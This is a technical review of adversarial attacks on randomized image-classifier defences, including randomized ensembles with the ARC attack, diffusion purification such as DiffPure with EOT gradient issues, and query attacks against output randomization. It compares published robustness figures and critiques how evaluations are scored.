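Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) make the theoretical case for randomized ensembles in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They start with any classifier and the best attack on it, then choose a second classifier that does as well as possible on the images this attack produces. They prove that using the first classifier most of the time and the second occasionally gives a lower error under attack than using the first alone, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture.

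The theorem assumes an attacker who is penalized for larger changes. This attacker has a reason to stop as soon as the first classifier fails, and the second classifier can correct some of those mistakes. The usual test sets a fixed bound and doesn't penalize the attacker for using all of it, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a defence called boosted adversarial training. It adversarially trains one network, then trains a second on adversarial examples for the first. Only one network runs for each prediction, so the defence needs no more computation at test time than a single model. Under PGD on the expected loss, it appeared about 15 percentage points more robust on CIFAR-10 than one adversarially trained network.

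### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers) that aims at the real models one at a time. For linear classifiers it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image and order the models from most to least likely.
2. For the next model, find the shortest route to its decision boundary.
3. Add a multiple of that direction to the current change, and rescale the result to the full size of the bound. If the boundary is within reach, the multiple is large enough to make this model fail whatever the earlier change was.
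4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy on the new image, and keep the new change unless accuracy has risen.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the remaining models.

In the two-pixel example, ARC starts with the change (−1, 0), which fools the first classifier and halves the accuracy. For the second classifier, it adds about 4 × (0, −1) and rescales the sum to (−0.24, −0.97). This fools the second classifier but no longer fools the first, so accuracy is 50% with either change. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers. It may still miss the best change, because it considers each model only once and in a fixed order.

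In a neural network, the boundary between the correct class and each wrong class is curved. ARC approximates the network as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to each boundary, and moves the image toward the nearest one. It goes through all the models 20 times, limits how far the image can move each time, and projects the result back into the bound. On CIFAR-100, considering only the four highest-scoring wrong classes cut the running time from 50 minutes to under four and changed the measured accuracy by 0.13 points.

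### Results on boosted ensembles

The tests used two networks of the same design, with the adversarially trained one drawn about 90% of the time. The bound was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Single model, PGD | Single model, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
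| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The CIFAR-10 row is for ResNet-20, a small network. The ensemble's apparent 15-point gain disappeared under ARC. Across five network designs on CIFAR-10, ARC left accuracy 14 to 20 points lower than PGD on the expected loss did.

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that these ensembles are less robust than a single adversarially trained model. They get a gap of about five points for ResNet-20 by comparing ARC on the ensemble with PGD on the single model. ARC was also the stronger attack on the single model, and the gap is 1.7 points when ARC is used on both. On SVHN, the ensemble was more robust than the single model under ARC, at 52.0% versus 49.0%.

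A simple calculation shows how much an attacker could achieve on CIFAR-10 without any averaging. Ordinary PGD on the first network fools it on 54.34% of images, and on those the ensemble can be right at most 10% of the time. PGD on the second network fools it on every image, so on the rest the ensemble can be right at most 90% of the time. Choosing the better of the two attacks for each image leaves an accuracy of at most

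$$0.5434\times 10\% + 0.4566\times 90\% \approx 46.5\%.$$

Two ordinary attacks would therefore have removed nearly all of the apparent gain. For SVHN, the same calculation with ARC's results on the individual networks gives at most 49.2%. That is below the 52.0% left after ARC attacked the whole ensemble, so ARC can also miss adversarial examples.

PGD on the expected loss did worse than attacking the first network alone, partly because it often failed to fool that network. For the ensemble to reach 61.1%, the first network must have classified at least 56.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 45.7% under direct PGD. The second network probably diverted the attack. It has no robustness, so its loss rises easily and can keep rising long after it misclassifies an image, but it makes only a tenth of the predictions.

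### Why random restarts did not help

Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran PGD on the expected loss with a random start, and then with ten random restarts. The bound for the ℓ2 column was 128/255.

| Attack on the ResNet-20 ensemble | Accuracy, ℓ2 | Accuracy, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from the original image | 69.21% | 61.10% |
| PGD from one random start | 69.28% | 62.80% |
| PGD with ten random restarts | 70.14% | 62.95% |
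| ARC | 55.44% | 40.71% |

Restarts normally make an attack stronger or leave it unchanged. Here they made it slightly weaker, because the attack kept the image with the highest expected loss, which sometimes fooled fewer models than an image from another restart. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the image with the lowest expected accuracy.

The restarts also make the comparison of the two attacks fairer. On CIFAR-10, ARC computes a gradient for each of ten classes and two networks at each of 20 steps, or about 400 gradients per image. Ten 20-step runs of PGD on the two networks also need about 400, so ARC's advantage did not come from extra computation.

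### Models that resist each other's adversarial examples

The same problem affects ensembles that other methods produce. DVERGE trains several models so that adversarial examples for one seldom fool the others. Three such models on CIFAR-10 each kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for another model but failed completely on those made for themselves. When the defence chose among the three with equal probability, its accuracy at a bound of 8/255 was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC.

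Fooling only one model per image would have left an accuracy of at least 66.7%, so ARC must have fooled two or three models at once on most images. In the two-pixel example, the attacker has to choose which classifier to fool, but the DVERGE models shared many adversarial examples that averaging the loss failed to find. Models that resist adversarial examples made against one another can still be fooled together by an attack that targets all of them.

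The gap was much smaller when each model was robust on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained up to eight networks from different random starting weights and drew one uniformly at random. ARC was only slightly stronger than PGD on the expected loss. Adding networks made the ensemble more robust, but by less than three points even with eight.

### When a random choice makes a model more robust

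Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when randomization can help at all. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the error rates of two models under the worst attack on each. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but cannot fool both with the same change. A random choice between the models beats the better one if and only if

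$$P > |\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

When this holds, the best defence draws each model half the time, and its error under the worst attack is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1+\eta_2-P).$$

For example, if the two error rates are 55% and 60% and P is 20%, choosing between the models at random gives an error rate of 47.5%. If P is 5% or less, the defender should always use the first model. The theorem holds for any two classifiers and any fixed set of permitted changes, including changes with no simple size limit.

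A split of 90% to 10% can therefore never be better than every other split. Yet when evaluators tried different probabilities under PGD on the expected loss, they kept finding an optimum near 90%, a sign that the attack was not measuring the defence's robustness correctly. Under ARC, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

For larger ensembles, with the models ordered from lowest to highest error, the 2023 paper proves that the ensemble's error lies between

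$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad \eta_M,$$

where M is the number of models. A randomized ensemble can never be less robust than its weakest member. Ensembles that average their models' scores have no such guarantee.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then designed a training method, BARRE, that makes every member robust. It adversarially trains one network, then adds others one at a time, training each on attacks against the whole ensemble, including the new network. The boosted defence of 2020 trained its second network only on attacks against the first, so the second network had no resistance to attacks on itself.

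They tested BARRE with ARC-R, a modified attack that goes through the models in random order so that it doesn't favour the first ones. They also tried averaging the models' probabilities before taking the loss. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) had introduced that version of the attack and used it, independently of ARC, to break boosted adversarial training. The table covers ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, and each network is drawn with equal probability. The middle row uses networks trained with MRBoost, the margin-boosting paper's method for ensembles that average their outputs.

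| Training | PGD, average loss | PGD, average probability | ARC | ARC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adversarial training | 49.31% | 49.34% | 46.73% | 45.77% |
| MRBoost | 49.65% | 49.61% | 47.74% | 46.66% |
| BARRE | 49.79% | 49.75% | 48.05% | 47.35% |

A single adversarially trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under ARC, so the BARRE ensemble gained 5.4 points. Independent training alone gained 3.8, so most of the benefit came from having several robust networks to choose from. BARRE was also about as robust as MRBoost ensembles that ran every network for each prediction, and it used a fraction of the computation. These gains are much smaller than the theory allows. The members' error rates were between 58% and 63%, which put the lower limit on the ensemble's error at about 13%, but its measured error was 52.7%. This is probably because adversarial examples for one member often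 fooled the others too.

Averaging probabilities made almost no difference here. It wouldn't fix the two-pixel example either. The average probability of the correct class is 0.523 at (−0.707, −0.707) and 0.570 at (−1, 0), so the attack would still choose the first point. With scores ten times as large, the values are 0.717 and 0.559, and the attack would choose the second. The more confident the models are, the closer their average probability is to their accuracy.

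Averaging the raw scores has a different weakness, which Pinot and colleagues had pointed out. One network can dominate the average if its scores are on a much larger scale than the other's. In the 2022 tests on boosted ensembles, averaging the scores instead of the losses made little or no difference.

### Gradient masking or the wrong objective

For the boosted ensembles, the gradient of the expected loss fits the definition of gradient masking. The individual networks' gradients do not, because ordinary PGD worked well on each network and ARC relied on those same gradients. But in the front-end ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built, each model's own gradient misled the attack.

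"Wrong objective" is therefore the more useful description, because the evaluator has to change the objective, either by attacking the members separately or by choosing between candidate images according to their expected error. BPDA would not help, since every component already has a correct gradient, and neither would more samples, since the average is already exact.

The expected loss can be a good objective for other randomized defences. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing and padding by averaging over its possible arrangements. Every arrangement passes through the same classifier, so a change that raises the loss under one is likely to raise it under many others. But the members of a randomized ensemble can have different weaknesses, especially if the defender trained them to.

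An evaluator can tell a wrong objective from a failed search by comparing the expected loss of the attack's result with that of an image known to fool the ensemble more often. Such an image might come from ARC or from PGD on a single member. If its expected loss is lower than that of the attack's result, the objective is wrong, because maximizing expected loss favors the less effective image. If its expected loss is higher, the attack failed to find it, and more steps or a random start may help. The two-pixel example is the first case, with losses of 0.585 for the known image and 0.648 for the attack's result. The example with opposite weights is the second, with losses of 0.681 and 0.313. For the boosted ResNet-20 ensemble, restarts raised the expected loss without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the objective was at least part of the problem.

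## Diffusion purification: EOT through a long random pipeline

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes DiffPure, a defence that adds enough noise to an image to drown out the attacker's change, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in about a hundred small steps, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The removal steps also use fresh random values, so an EOT attack has to average gradients that each pass through the whole chain.

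### How the defence works

DiffPure first turns the input x into

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal values. The setting t* controls the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1, a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule α is then about 0.90, so every pixel keeps 95% of its value and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually code pixel values from −1 to 1, and a bound of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make.

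The second stage reverses the process. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image. The defence then subtracts a little of that noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs training on adversarial examples.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and unaltered images get closer as the noise increases. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label a purified image correctly. Enough noise to make the two distributions identical would also erase the picture, so the choice of t* is a compromise. At t* = 0.1, the defence classified 89.0% of unaltered images correctly.

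### Why one gradient costs so much

In principle EOT suits this defence, because the noise doesn't depend on the image and every step is differentiable. The difficulty is computing the gradient for even one draw. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the length of the chain. *DiffAttack* (2023) names memory as one of three obstacles to attacking these defences, along with randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients. Evaluators have tried four ways round the memory problem:

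- BPDA treats the whole purifier as the identity function in the backward pass.
- The adjoint method stores almost nothing and reconstructs the intermediate images by solving the equations in reverse.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker backpropagates through those.
- Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs it.

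Only checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the defence as it runs. The adjoint method would also give it if the solver were perfect, but real solvers take finite steps. For the equation dx/dt = −x with a step size of 0.1, each forward step multiplies x by 0.9 and each reverse step multiplies it by 1.1. After a hundred steps forwards and a hundred back, x starts at 1 and ends at 0.37 instead of returning to 1, so an attacker would compute most of the slopes at the wrong values of x. With steps a tenth as large over the same time interval, x ends at 0.90.

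Computing time limits all four methods except BPDA. An attack on 512 images with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs about two million gradients. If each gradient passes through 100 denoising steps, the attack must backpropagate through the network about 200 million times. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, estimate that an attack of this size would take almost ten days on one A100 GPU, even with 30 denoising steps.

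### The evaluations from 2022 to 2024

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure using AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples and adjoint gradients. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five points more than the best adversarially trained model of the same design without extra data. Lee and Kim then replaced the adjoint gradients with those of a surrogate that had 20 denoising steps instead of 100. *ADBM* (2024) repeated the strongest of their attacks with exact gradients computed with checkpointing.

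| Year | Attack with EOT | Gradient | Steps × samples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 100 (default) × 20 | 70.64% |
| 2023 | BPDA | Identity | 100 × 20 | 81.45% |
| 2023 | PGD | Adjoint | 200 × 20 | 74.38% |
| 2023 | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 100 × 20 | 63.60% |
| 2023 | PGD | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | 46.84% |
| 2024 | PGD | Exact | 200 × 20 | 45.83% |

The two PGD attacks of 2023 used the same number of samples, so better gradients explain the fall in accuracy from 74% to 47%. The exact gradient lowered it by only one more point, well within sampling error. A coarser surrogate, with four denoising steps instead of 20, lowered accuracy only to 62.93%.

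Lee and Kim also tested a version of the purifier that adds noise at the start but none during denoising. This version used few enough steps that they could backpropagate through all of them. Accuracy under PGD with EOT was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The two attacks differed only in how they computed the gradient, so about half of the apparent robustness came from errors in the adjoint gradients.

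These results also weaken the case for random denoising. Nie and colleagues measured 39.86% for a purifier without noise in its denoising steps, 31 points below the full defence, and suggested that randomness explained the difference. The difference was 11 points with Lee and Kim's better gradients, and under five in *ADBM*, which used exact gradients and another noise-free denoiser. The three comparisons use somewhat different purifiers, but most of the benefit of the extra noise disappeared as the attacks improved.

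BPDA was the weakest attack in the table, although evaluators had considered it the strongest practical one for purifiers. It works when a defence returns nearly the same image it was given. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression change unattacked images little, while diffusion purifiers change them much more. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 after it.

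Evaluating defences with a poor gradient can also rank them wrongly. GDMP is a purifier that guides the image towards its input during denoising to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it with guidance based on each of two similarity measures, and with no guidance.

| Similarity measure | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
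| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a defender would choose the last one for its accuracy on unaltered images. Under the better attack, that version is by far the weakest, presumably because the pull towards the input also restores the attacker's change.

### Faults in the exact gradients

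Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if it is implemented correctly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found several faults in earlier implementations. Some attacks purified EOT samples one at a time, which was so slow that they used very few. In others, rounding made the backward pass call the denoising network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. None of the earlier implementations backpropagated through the guidance that GDMP uses to pull the sample toward the input.

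That last omission hid nearly all the weakness of the MimicDiffusion defence, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only through the pull. The pull is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the missing derivatives restored and 128 samples per step, robust accuracy fell to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

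For DiffPure, the gain from corrected code is less clear. Kassis and colleagues scored a single purification, as is usual, and measured 48.05% accuracy with only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in an earlier exact-gradient evaluation. But Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with a surrogate and 200 steps. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, which gives a margin of error of about six points, so the two results agree, though the corrected gradients needed far fewer steps.

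### One purification, a majority vote or the worst case

Most of the later drop came with a new scoring rule. Suppose the defence classifies an attacked image correctly in 70% of purifications. If it takes a majority vote over ten purifications and the attacker needs at least six errors, the attack fails 95% of the time. Under the persistent-attacker rule, where one error in ten is enough, the attack fails 3% of the time.

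Kassis and colleagues applied both rules to DiffPure with a larger classifier. Each attack took up to 100 steps with ten EOT samples.

| Gradient | Majority of ten | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |

With exact gradients, the choice of rule changes the result by 22 points. Neither column can be compared with the figures for one purification. The worst-case rule is stricter than its name suggests, because the evaluation tests ten purifications at every step of the attack. Over 100 steps, that is up to 1,000 random purifications per image, so even very rare errors can count as successful attacks. Running unaltered images through the same number of purifications would show how many of the failures the attack caused.

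Kassis and colleagues conclude that a defender should take a majority vote over several purifications instead of relying on one. Lee and Kim, however, had found that combining runs raised accuracy on unaltered images but left robust accuracy about the same.

Better gradients still strengthen an attack when the rule stays fixed. Kassis and colleagues reran two published attacks with their corrected code, and worst-case accuracy fell from 33.79% to 15.63% for the first and from 22.66% to 10.16% for the second. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) presented the second attack in *DiffHammer*. They argue that averaging over all purifications gives EOT a poor direction, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

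Under the majority rule, this selective attack beat ordinary averaging by three images out of 256 on DiffPure but was clearly worse on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues conclude that averaging needs no such correction once the gradients are right, and they dismiss the differences under the worst-case rule as random variation. On DiffPure, however, the selective attack beat averaging by 18 images under that rule, more than sampling error would usually produce. An attacker who needs only one misclassification has good reason to concentrate on the weakest purifications, so each attack may suit a different rule.

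The effect of using more samples is the least well isolated. In Liu and Wei's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with one draw per step and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. Some of that 12.6-point drop may come from EOT's extra computation. Even the full drop is less than half of what Lee and Kim got from better gradients with the same number of samples.

### Smooth changes beyond the usual bound

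Kassis and colleagues also attacked the majority vote with changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, because the purifier's noise easily masks sharp changes to single pixels. The attack learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel. It limits the change using LPIPS instead of the 8/255 bound. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look. With 128 EOT samples, the attack reduced the accuracy of the larger CIFAR-10 model to 3.13%.

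Some changes to single pixels may exceed 8/255, so this figure can't replace the 39.45% measured under that bound. The extra samples may also have contributed to the drop. The result does show that the purifier fails to remove some of the hard-to-see changes it was designed to remove.

*TARO* (2026) reports the same attack with 20 EOT samples on two purifiers, a one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure. Accuracy fell to 0.0% with both. The paper also proposes a new purifier that did substantially better, including on adversarial examples computed against the DiffPure version. Those examples test only a transfer attack, and stronger direct attacks may lower the new purifier's accuracy, as they lowered DiffPure's 70.64%.

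### Is EOT a transfer attack?

Liu and Wei doubt that EOT can measure the robustness of these defences at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each set of random values turns the purifier and classifier into a different fixed model.
2. The attacker computes gradients with one set of values, and the defence classifies the finished image with another.
3. The attacker is therefore optimizing against one model and being scored on a different one, which is a transfer attack.
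4. EOT replaces the first model with an average over many, but the score still comes from a single draw.

The difference between draws is unusually large in diffusion purification. Liu and Wei found that, measured by variance, the random values affected the purified image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. They then compared attacks on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255 and on ImageNet at 4/255, using BPDA for the ImageNet attacks.

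| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Computed on one fixed draw, tested on another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| New draws, no averaging | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| New draws, with EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Computed and tested on the same fixed draw | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Liu and Wei also measured the correlation between the directions in which different attacks changed the image, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Attacks on two different fixed draws had an average correlation of 0.08. The EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with an attack on one fixed draw. They conclude that EOT is only slightly better than transferring an attack between draws.

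The accuracy figures don't support that comparison very well. Transferring from one fixed draw lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about nine points, while EOT lowered it by about 27. Lee and Kim's EOT attack on a very similar purifier left accuracy at 46.84%.

A correlation of 0.17 is also less damning than it looks, because no single image can match every draw. Treat the best change for each draw as a vector of length 1, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The average of m such vectors then has a correlation with the vector for a new draw of

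$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

As m grows, this approaches √ρ. With ρ = 0.0818, the value Liu and Wei measured, the limit is 0.29. Ten draws would give 0.20 and twenty 0.23. PGD doesn't average vectors this way, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that EOT had covered more than half the distance to the best possible correlation. An attacker can't approach a correlation of 1 without knowing the draw.

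Liu and Wei explain the accuracy figures with a geometric model in which a change fools the classifier if enough of it points in one harmful direction. They tested this on an ordinary classifier by rotating random changes towards an adversarial one, and accuracy usually dropped sharply at some angle. For the purifier, the model predicts that attacks with a higher correlation will reduce accuracy more. The results agree with this prediction, but no attack had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so most of the predicted curve is untested. Liu and Wei expect that EOT with many more samples would lower accuracy further.

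### The attacker who knows the draw

The fourth step of the argument has a more basic problem. If the defence draws new values after the attacker submits the image, the expected score on one draw equals the average score over all draws, so the attacker should maximize the average error even though the score comes from one draw. EOT can fail to do this because it raises the average loss instead of the average error, as happened with randomized ensembles, or because it uses too few samples.

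The fixed-draw test changes the rules of the attack. Let e(δ, r) be 1 if the model makes a mistake on the changed image with random values r, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[e(\delta,r)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_{\delta}\,e(\delta,r)\right].$$

On the left, the attacker chooses one change before the draw, while on the right, the attacker sees the draw first and chooses the best change for it. The earlier one-pixel ensemble, where raising the pixel fools one classifier and lowering it fools the other, shows how large the gap can be. Even with accurate gradients, an attacker who doesn't know which classifier will run can cause errors at most half the time, but one who knows can cause an error every time.

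This supports the objection that a fixed-draw attacker has more access than the usual white-box attacker, who knows the distribution of the random draws but not their values. Liu and Wei attribute the whole difference between 71.9% and 23.7% to gradient masking, but some of it may be real protection from keeping the draw secret. The stronger EOT attack by Lee and Kim suggests that about half of the difference came from a weak search, but it is unknown how much of the rest came from secrecy.

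The fixed-draw test still shows that the gradients through the denoising steps are good enough to follow once the randomness is removed, since PGD reduced accuracy to 23.7%. The result also applies directly to a system that reuses the same random seed, for instance to make its answers reproducible.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a similar test, and Liu and Wei cite its result as 16.8%. The earlier paper concludes that these defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot purify adversarial changes. That is hard to reconcile with Liu and Wei's results for different amounts of noise. When the attacker knew the random draw, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.1% after ten noising steps to 8.6% after 50 and 23.7% after 100. Liu and Wei also found that, for a fixed draw, purification shrank the differences between nearby images to about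 a quarter. A purifier that shrinks the attacker's change should give some protection even when the attacker knows the draw.

### How much robustness is left

On the evidence, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most about 46% under the usual rules, where the attacker doesn't know the random draw, the input is purified once and the perturbation bound is 8/255. An ordinary classifier without purification keeps close to 0% at that bound, so the defence may well add some robustness, but it adds less than adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained model of the same design kept 66.0% under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack. Putting the purifier in front of a larger adversarially trained model reduced that model's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

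A better attack might push the 46% below the 23.7% from the fixed-draw test. If PGD were a perfect attack, 23.7% would be a lower bound, because a perfect attacker who knows the draw does at least as well as one who doesn't. But PGD is not perfect, so a better attack might also lower the fixed-draw figure.

The ImageNet figures are even looser, because evaluators could not run as much computation. Lee and Kim ran only 20 attack steps, and DiffPure kept 38.7% accuracy, about the same as the best adversarially trained model they compared it with. Kassis and colleagues later ran 100 steps with 16 samples and exact gradients on a different classifier. DiffPure kept 29.7% accuracy with a majority vote over eight purifications, compared with the 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported for one purification.

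## Averaging in attacks that only query the model

Query attacks use only a model's outputs, so a defence that spoils gradients doesn't directly hinder them. If a query attack finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradients were probably misleading. For this reason, *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes such attacks as a way to uncover obfuscated gradients.

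Randomness makes query attacks a weaker check for gradient masking. These attacks compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the image, and when the outputs also vary at random, the comparison doesn't reliably show whether the change helped.

### How noise misleads a random search

Square Attack, the query attack in AutoAttack's standard version, works by random search. It keeps a current image and a record of that image's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Each step has three parts:

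1. Change the pixels in a randomly placed square, staying within the bound.
2. Query the model and compute the new margin.
3. If the new margin is lower than the recorded one, keep the change and record the new margin.

Suppose a step is harmful to the attack because it raises the true margin by 0.1, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every measured margin. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, which is 14 times the true difference. Averaging m outputs for each measurement divides the noise by √m, so the attack accepts the harmful step with probability

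$$\Phi\left(-0.1\sqrt{m/2}\right).$$

Averaging also multiplies the queries by m, which leaves fewer steps within a fixed budget.

| Outputs averaged (m) | Chance of accepting the harmful step | Steps within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 41% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 31% | 200 |
| 100 | 24% | 100 |

The real attack has a further problem, because it records the lowest margin it has measured and doesn't measure that image again. After 100 measurements of images with about the same true margin, the lowest is typically 2.5 below the true margin by chance. A new image whose true margin is 0.1 lower measures below that record only 0.8% of the time, so the search almost stops and more queries barely help. The attacker can avoid this by measuring the current image again at every step, which doubles the number of queries.

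### When averaging a hundred outputs is not enough

Khan, Khan and colleagues (*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, 2019) defended a network by adding Gaussian noise to its output probabilities. They tested this defense against ZOO, a query attack that estimates the slope of the loss at one pixel by comparing the loss just above and just below the pixel's current value. Noise with a variance of one millionth was enough to block the attack. Averaging 10, 50 or 100 outputs did not improve the attack's success rate, even with twice as many iterations.

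The loss that ZOO uses explains much of this. It contains the logarithm of the runner-up class's probability, which can be tiny when the network is confident. Suppose that probability is 0.00001. Noise with a variance of one millionth has a standard deviation of 0.001, which is 100 times the probability. Averaging 100 outputs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0001, still ten times the probability. The attacker would need to average 10,000 outputs to make the two equal.

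A white-box attack on the same defence succeeded after averaging over a few samples. Adding noise to a probability does not affect how the probability changes with the image, so backpropagation still computes the correct gradients. The averaged query attack had failed even though the model had many adversarial examples and usable gradients. Khan and colleagues claimed protection only against query attacks and said that output noise does not stop white-box or transfer attacks.

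### Random crops and rotations

Ali and colleagues tested two random changes to the input: cropping the image to at least 80% of its size and enlarging it again, and rotating it by up to 10 degrees in either direction. They added each to adversarially trained networks and compared it with Random Noise Defense, an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the image. They attacked the networks using Square Attack with 10,000 steps and a bound of 12.75/255. The attack used 100,000 queries per image when averaging 10 outputs and 500,000 when averaging 50. The table gives robust accuracy.

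| Network and dataset | Outputs averaged | No randomness | Noise | Crop | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

Ali and colleagues conclude that averaging 50 outputs seriously weakens the noise defence but not the transformations. The table can't support that conclusion, because they used different networks for the two average sizes. An evaluator would have to run both sizes on the same network to see what averaging does.

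The defended models also took a majority vote over as many random predictions as the attack averaged. When Ali and colleagues removed the vote from the ResNet-18 model, accuracy with random crops fell from 48.4% to 26.4%, below the 36.1% of the network without randomness. Much of this drop probably came from the scoring, which checks for a mistake at every step. An image that the model misclassifies in only 0.1% of draws would almost never pass all 10,000 checks.

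The gain depended on the rotation being random. With the rotation fixed at 1, 5 or 10 degrees, accuracy was 36.1%, 31.7% and 26.6%, no better than without rotation. The gain could come from noise disrupting the attacker's search, or from voting over many views of the image. Attacking a vote over 50 fixed angles would distinguish these explanations, because the attacker would then face no noise.

### Random Logit Scaling

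Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, leave the image alone and multiply all the network's raw scores, or logits, by one random factor s:

$$z' = s\,z,\qquad s\sim \text{Uniform}(a,b),\quad a>0.$$

Because s is positive, the highest score stays the highest and the predicted label never changes. The defence therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also doesn't remove any adversarial examples, so the defended model has the same accuracy under the worst attack as the undefended model. On an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 100% of images. The defence can protect the model only by making adversarial examples harder to find.

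The scaling stops the search in the way described above. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the attack draws s = 1, so it records 2. A better image with a true margin of 1.8 scores below 2 only if its own factor is below 1.11. This happens 6% of the time if s ranges from 0.5 to 10, and 0.06% of the time if s ranges up to 1,000. The attack still detects an image that the model misclassifies, because the margin is then negative whatever the factor, but it tends to find one early or not at all.

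Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on ResNet-18 with a bound of 12.75/255 and averaged up to 100 outputs per step. The table gives the attack's success rate. The first three rows come from 2,000 images and the last three from 1,000, with step limits that follow from the study's general budget of 10,000 queries.

| Outputs averaged | Steps allowed | Scaling, 0.5–10 | Scaling, 0.5–1,000 | Noise on image | Noise on logits |
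|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 77.4% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 82.7% | 69.9% |
| 25 | 400 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 97.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 200 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.7% | 84.4% |

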